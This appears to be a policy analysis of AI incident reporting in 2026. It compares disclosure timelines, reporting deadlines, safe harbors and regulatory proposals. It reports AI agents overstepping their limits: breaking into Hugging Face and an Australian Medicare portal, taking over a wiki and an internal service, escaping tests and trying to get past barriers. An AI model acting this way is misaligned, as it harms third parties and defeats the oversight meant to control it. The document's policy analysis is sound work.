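The numbers in parentheses are days since the event, or since the first event if there were several. They are ranges where a company gave only the month.

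| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | First to tell the public | Legal duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 (9) | July 20 (9) | European Commission, by July 21 | July 16 (5) | Hugging Face | Disputed in the EU; California officials said no |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May 11 to July 2 | Weeks before September 4 | Not stated | European Commission, by September 7 | September 4 (116) | Outside researchers | Doubtful in the EU |
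| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 (55) | September 10 (84) | Same notice | September 23 (97) | Australia's prime minister | None known |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | July 24 (85–114) | July 27 (88–117) | European Commission, before July 30 | July 30 (91–120) | Anthropic | Disputed in the EU |
| Meta, one company | Not stated | Late July | Not stated | Not stated | August 5 | The Information | Disputed in the EU |
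| Google, three companies | May | July 27–31 (57–91) | Not stated | US authorities, no date | September 18 (110–140) | The Wall Street Journal | Disputed in the EU |
| Anthropic, visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Not stated | October 8 | Same notice | October 9 | Anthropic | None known |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 (72) | October 7 (81) | Same notice | October 9 (83) | Anthropic and the police | None known |

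The table leaves out ten other incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September and October, because too few of their dates are public. It also can't include incidents that companies found but didn't disclose, so it probably makes the industry look more open than it was.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released in November. It puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI's email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, a gap of just under 83 days. The 84-day figure in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to July 18, which appears to be a mistake for June 18.

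For four of the incidents, the dates show how long the developer took to find the problem and how long it then took to tell the affected party. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and told the company the same day. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the first of its hacks and three more to send notices. It found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days and took another nine to notify the affected party. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion within 55 days and then took at least 29 to report it. Most of the delay came before discovery, even in the Medicare case, which had the longest known wait afterward.

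A deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and notice. If a 72-hour rule had covered all four notices, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner and the Philadelphia police six days sooner, but the other two notices would have arrived no earlier. A 15-day rule would have sped up only the Australian notice, by 14 days. Even these gains assume that the rule requires notice to the affected party. The state laws and the EU's rule send reports to a government office. The affected party was itself a government office in Australia and Philadelphia, but it usually wouldn't be.

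### What companies did without being forced

At their best, companies did more in 2026 than any reporting law required. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach a day after tracing it, whereas California law would have allowed 15 days for a confidential report of a few lines. In August, OpenAI published the alerts its staff had failed to act on and let METR and Redwood read the agents' transcripts. Anthropic searched its old test records without waiting for a complaint. In October, as Anderson reported, Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved in its latest cases.

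Voluntary accounts can also include information that no official would have thought to request. For example, a reporting form designed in 2025 would probably not have included a question about agents organizing themselves on a message board.

Publication also allows outside experts to help. Arnold and Llerena note that experts examined the Hugging Face story within days, and that many of the good questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A confidential report can't benefit from that scrutiny. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) describes SB 53 as requiring "public incident reporting", but the law makes only the developers' safety frameworks public, not their incident reports.

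The weakness of this argument is that its best example is an incident the victim had already made public. In the Medicare case, nobody outside had noticed, and OpenAI took at least four weeks to send an email. METR and Redwood had six days to investigate and were given a list of subjects they could not examine.

A company with a legal duty to report can also publish more than the law requires. The EU's duty evidently didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from doing so, since it was already in force when they published their long accounts. Companies might become more guarded if fines were likely, but that concern bears on how governments should treat the reports, not whether they should require them.

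AI developers did little voluntary incident reporting before 2026. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about one at any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish regular, detailed reports, but these covered misuse of their models by criminals and foreign governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the institute could not establish how they used the agreement.

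### What companies left out

The strongest argument for a duty to report is that companies free to decide what to disclose will sometimes withhold incidents. Google decided that the public didn't need to know about three break-ins. OpenAI published its disclosure framework on September 16, six days after emailing Australia, and the accompanying reports didn't mention the Medicare portal. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", while the six reports in the first batch came from faster tracks.

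The Slow Track has a good security reason, since publishing a flaw before the owner has fixed it invites other intruders. But it also means that the public hears about incidents with victims last. OpenAI still promises an initial notice as soon as possible, though the company decides when that is.

Companies can also benefit from staying silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, as Anthropic found in October. A general duty to report would remove much of this disadvantage, because a company would no longer look worse than its rivals merely for reporting.

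The standard objection to mandatory reporting is that developers still decide which incidents count, and this is true under current laws. Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* listed "major cyber-attacks" among the incidents developers would have to report, and a reader in 2025 could reasonably have expected the Hugging Face breach to qualify.

Arnold and Llerena attribute part of the problem to a circular requirement, since often nobody can tell whether an event shows an increased catastrophic risk without the information the report is supposed to supply. They would base the duty to report on how much an event could change the government's understanding of the risks. Surprising events, security failures and signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities would qualify even if they caused no harm. Because that standard is vaguer than a count of deaths, they also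 want regulators to have the power to define it in rules and revise it.

Another reply concerns how the government handled the report. According to Information Age, OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it only after nine days. KBIA reports that ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. None of the public's 13-day wait after the email was due to a failure to report.

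Mandatory reporting requires someone competent to receive the reports, but that is a reason to fund an office, not to leave reporting optional. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a system in which companies would have to report specified incidents and could report others voluntarily. The public could also file reports, which is important because outsiders were the first to reveal the wiki takeover.

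### Four incidents in 307

US securities law is an example of a disclosure duty that leaves companies to judge what is important enough to report. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether publicly known AI incidents at listed companies appeared in those companies' reports to investors.

They started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, and took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each one they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific thing they found:

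| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. The incidents that did appear tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business.

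Severity had no detectable effect on whether companies disclosed an incident or its legal consequences. They did so for two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but with seven disclosures in total, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The main result seems solid. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents coded as undisclosed and found nothing their searches had missed. On a second look, they moved one incident from the second row to the first, which would bring the first row's total to five of 307. The sample is lopsided, since Alphabet and Meta account for 167 incidents, but 92.5% of incidents still had no specific disclosure when the researchers excluded the five companies with the most incidents.

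These findings don't show that the companies broke the law, because companies have to disclose only what is material, meaning roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla do not claim that any of the 307 incidents was material. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and its data end in July 2026.

Investor protection rules look like a poor substitute for an AI reporting law. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding an item for AI incidents to the form that companies use to announce major events. They would also reverse the 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) object that these changes allow OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose less than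 their listed competitors. Covering private developers would be an improvement, but the proposal would still require disclosure only of incidents that are material to investors, and a false tip to a police department would not be material at any large developer.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its proposals two months after the Hugging Face breach, and they address most of the gaps above.

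Its first recommendation is to require reports of near misses. The obvious candidate for such a report would be the OpenAI agents' takeover of an internal service in early July. According to Hoefer, near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows a single failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents for similar reasons and lists uses for the information, from finding new risks to pricing insurance.

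By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were sorting through tens of thousands of odd episodes. An agency that received a separate report on each one would learn very little. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports and file them periodically. A sensible division would be a quarterly summary of agents' failed attempts to get past a barrier and a prompt individual report whenever one succeeds.

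The second recommendation, to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, would include every incident in the table except possibly the German wiki. Developers also tend to have their most capable models in-house, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company required to report only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum for the assessments.

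Third, GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET had already called for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Investigators under either proposal could examine the subjects that OpenAI kept off limits to METR and Redwood. Such investigations are slow and expensive, so "sufficiently serious" has to exclude most cases, probably including those in which an agent fills in a web form.

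GovAI's next two recommendations are more technical. More reliable agent attribution would help a victim work out whose agent it is dealing with. Hugging Face announced its breach without knowing which model was responsible, and a small organization might never have found out. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. These would help with old incidents if they required developers to keep the data for longer than the usual 90 days.

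The sixth recommendation is to try safe harbors, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. The last is for governments to require a plan for fixing each failure, check that the developer carries it out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry. Passing on the lessons would matter most for shared faults like Irregular's open connection.

GovAI's list does less about slow detection, which accounted for the largest part of the delays, because developers can keep logs without reading them. A duty to monitor agents while they run would probably have shortened the delays more than any reporting deadline. Australia's planned security controls might include such a duty.

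### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose that an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a clinic's booking system. The developer sends the government an honest report with four statements in it:

1. Two weeks earlier, an engineer noticed that a network filter was off.
2. The team restarted the test without fixing it.
3. The agent got out through that gap.
4. The clinic lost a day's appointments.

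The clinic's lawyer could use the four statements, in order, to argue the main elements of a negligence claim: that the developer could foresee the danger, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the shutdown, and that there was a loss. American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, so the developer's report would supply much of the clinic's case. A vaguer report saying that "an unexpected interaction of systems" had occurred would be far safer for the company but nearly useless to a regulator.

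Confidentiality solves only part of this problem. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but that alone doesn't stop a plaintiff who has already sued from demanding the developer's copy. The state attorney general, who can seek penalties, may also receive the reports.

Companies can have their lawyers direct an investigation, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, so that much of the discussion stays privileged. This doesn't make the underlying facts secret, but people outside the company see less of the candid discussion.

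IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. This protection could take several forms. A narrow safe harbor would keep the report out of evidence but let a plaintiff prove its case from logs and witnesses. Another kind would waive or reduce the government's own penalty. The broadest would block the plaintiff's lawsuit altogether, leaving it uncompensated because the developer had filed a report.

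Aviation has long protected people who voluntarily report their mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days to a program run by NASA. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. An AI version with the same limits might cover a paperwork error or a near miss, but not a deliberate cover-up or an attack that injured someone.

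A safe harbor also needs a penalty for not reporting, or a company could choose to stay silent. The IAPS proposal includes sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it. Representative Moran's federal bill is less strict. According to the Gladewater Mirror, it encourages good-faith reports and protects sensitive information. The announcement doesn't mention any protection from lawsuits.

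### Six hours or fifteen days

Governments disagree widely about how fast a report should arrive.

| Where | Deadline | What a company must report | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6 hours | AI-related security incidents | Guidelines of November 4, 2026 |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | In force from 2027 |
| United States, securities rules | 4 business days after the company finds the incident material | Cybersecurity incidents important to investors | In force |
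| United States, Moran's bill | 7 days | Dangerous activity, including attempts to evade oversight | Proposed |
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Serious incidents | In force |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Critical safety incidents | In force |
| China | "Promptly" or "timely" | Unlawful content and users' misuse | In force |
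| Australia | Not yet set | AI incidents | Planned |

India's reporting requirement is the strictest as written. Aryan reports in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* that it applies to government bodies and private companies, and isn't limited to frontier developers. India has had a six-hour limit for ordinary cyber incidents since 2022, so this extends a familiar rule. Six hours is enough time to report that an incident has happened and name a contact, but rarely enough to explain the cause. CERT-In may also receive many reports about minor faults in ordinary business software. It also isn't clear that an AI agent's attack on someone else's computers would count as the developer's own security incident.

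The instruction to keep logs for 180 days may be the more useful part of India's guidelines. Logs kept that long would have covered the whole period between the event and the notice for both the Medicare intrusion and the Philadelphia tip.

Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. A separate set covers deepfakes and other synthetic media. The institute notes that these rules are about controlling information and aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks. Under these rules, at least, DeepSeek might have to report a forbidden chatbot answer but not a model that broke into a foreign company's server.

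In 2026, a broad definition of a reportable incident with a long deadline would have revealed more than a narrow definition with a short one. If California's officials read the law correctly, the state would still have received no report on Hugging Face had the deadline been one day instead of 15. Speed matters most to the party whose passwords are exposed. Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the incident. This seems better than having the developer spend the first day drafting a root cause analysis.

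### What strict rules would cost

Requiring reports is cheap compared with requiring good security, as the Commerce Department's low estimate for its own proposed rule suggested in 2024. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, considered much more demanding systems. They examined seven sets of US security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and compared four options for AI developers:

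| Option | Who takes part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Volunteers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Whoever cooperates | Low | Low | Low |

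Government regulation would require a law from Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Inspectors would visit developers, government teams would test their security by trying to break in, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues consider this the most promising defense against foreign states, but they expect high costs and warn that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms. Self-regulation avoids those costs but leaves security uneven across developers.

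These ratings are the researchers' judgments of whole systems, not measurements. Incident reporting appears in each of the first three options, including the low-burden one, so the expense of inspections isn't a good argument against a duty to report. But the study suggests that a reporting duty alone would achieve little. The researchers found that rules work less well when the agency in charge lacks expertise or when nobody verifies compliance or enforces the rules. The White House's approach to AI incidents in late 2026 was closest to the last row because it had no stated penalties.

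Mitch and colleagues don't favor either voluntary disclosure or mandated reporting. They say the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become and how much one trusts the market to reward security. The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for relying on the market, since some of the harm fell on organizations that weren't customers of the developers involved and so couldn't respond by switching to a competitor.

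### Which companies want a duty

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law, and its co-founder Jack Clark said it would bring "real accountability", according to Jacobs. OpenAI was more reserved in 2025 and welcomed the law mainly because it might fit with future federal rules. Meta called it a constructive step, though it had refused to sign the EU's Code two months earlier. Opponents included the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, which warned that the law would discourage startups, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which said the law's approach could entrench the largest companies. These objections are weak when applied to incident reports, because hardly any startups train models above California's computing threshold, and the law sets no penalty for developers with revenue under $500 million.

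By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position. It called for a stronger SB 53, and both companies told Australia's parliament that they would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Their chief executives' proposals go beyond incident reports. Amodei has asked for legal limits on self-improving AI, and Altman has asked for pre-release standards and a liability regime.

So far this is mostly support for a principle. A company's position on the wider definition that California dropped in 2025, and on the penalty for ignoring it, would be more informative.
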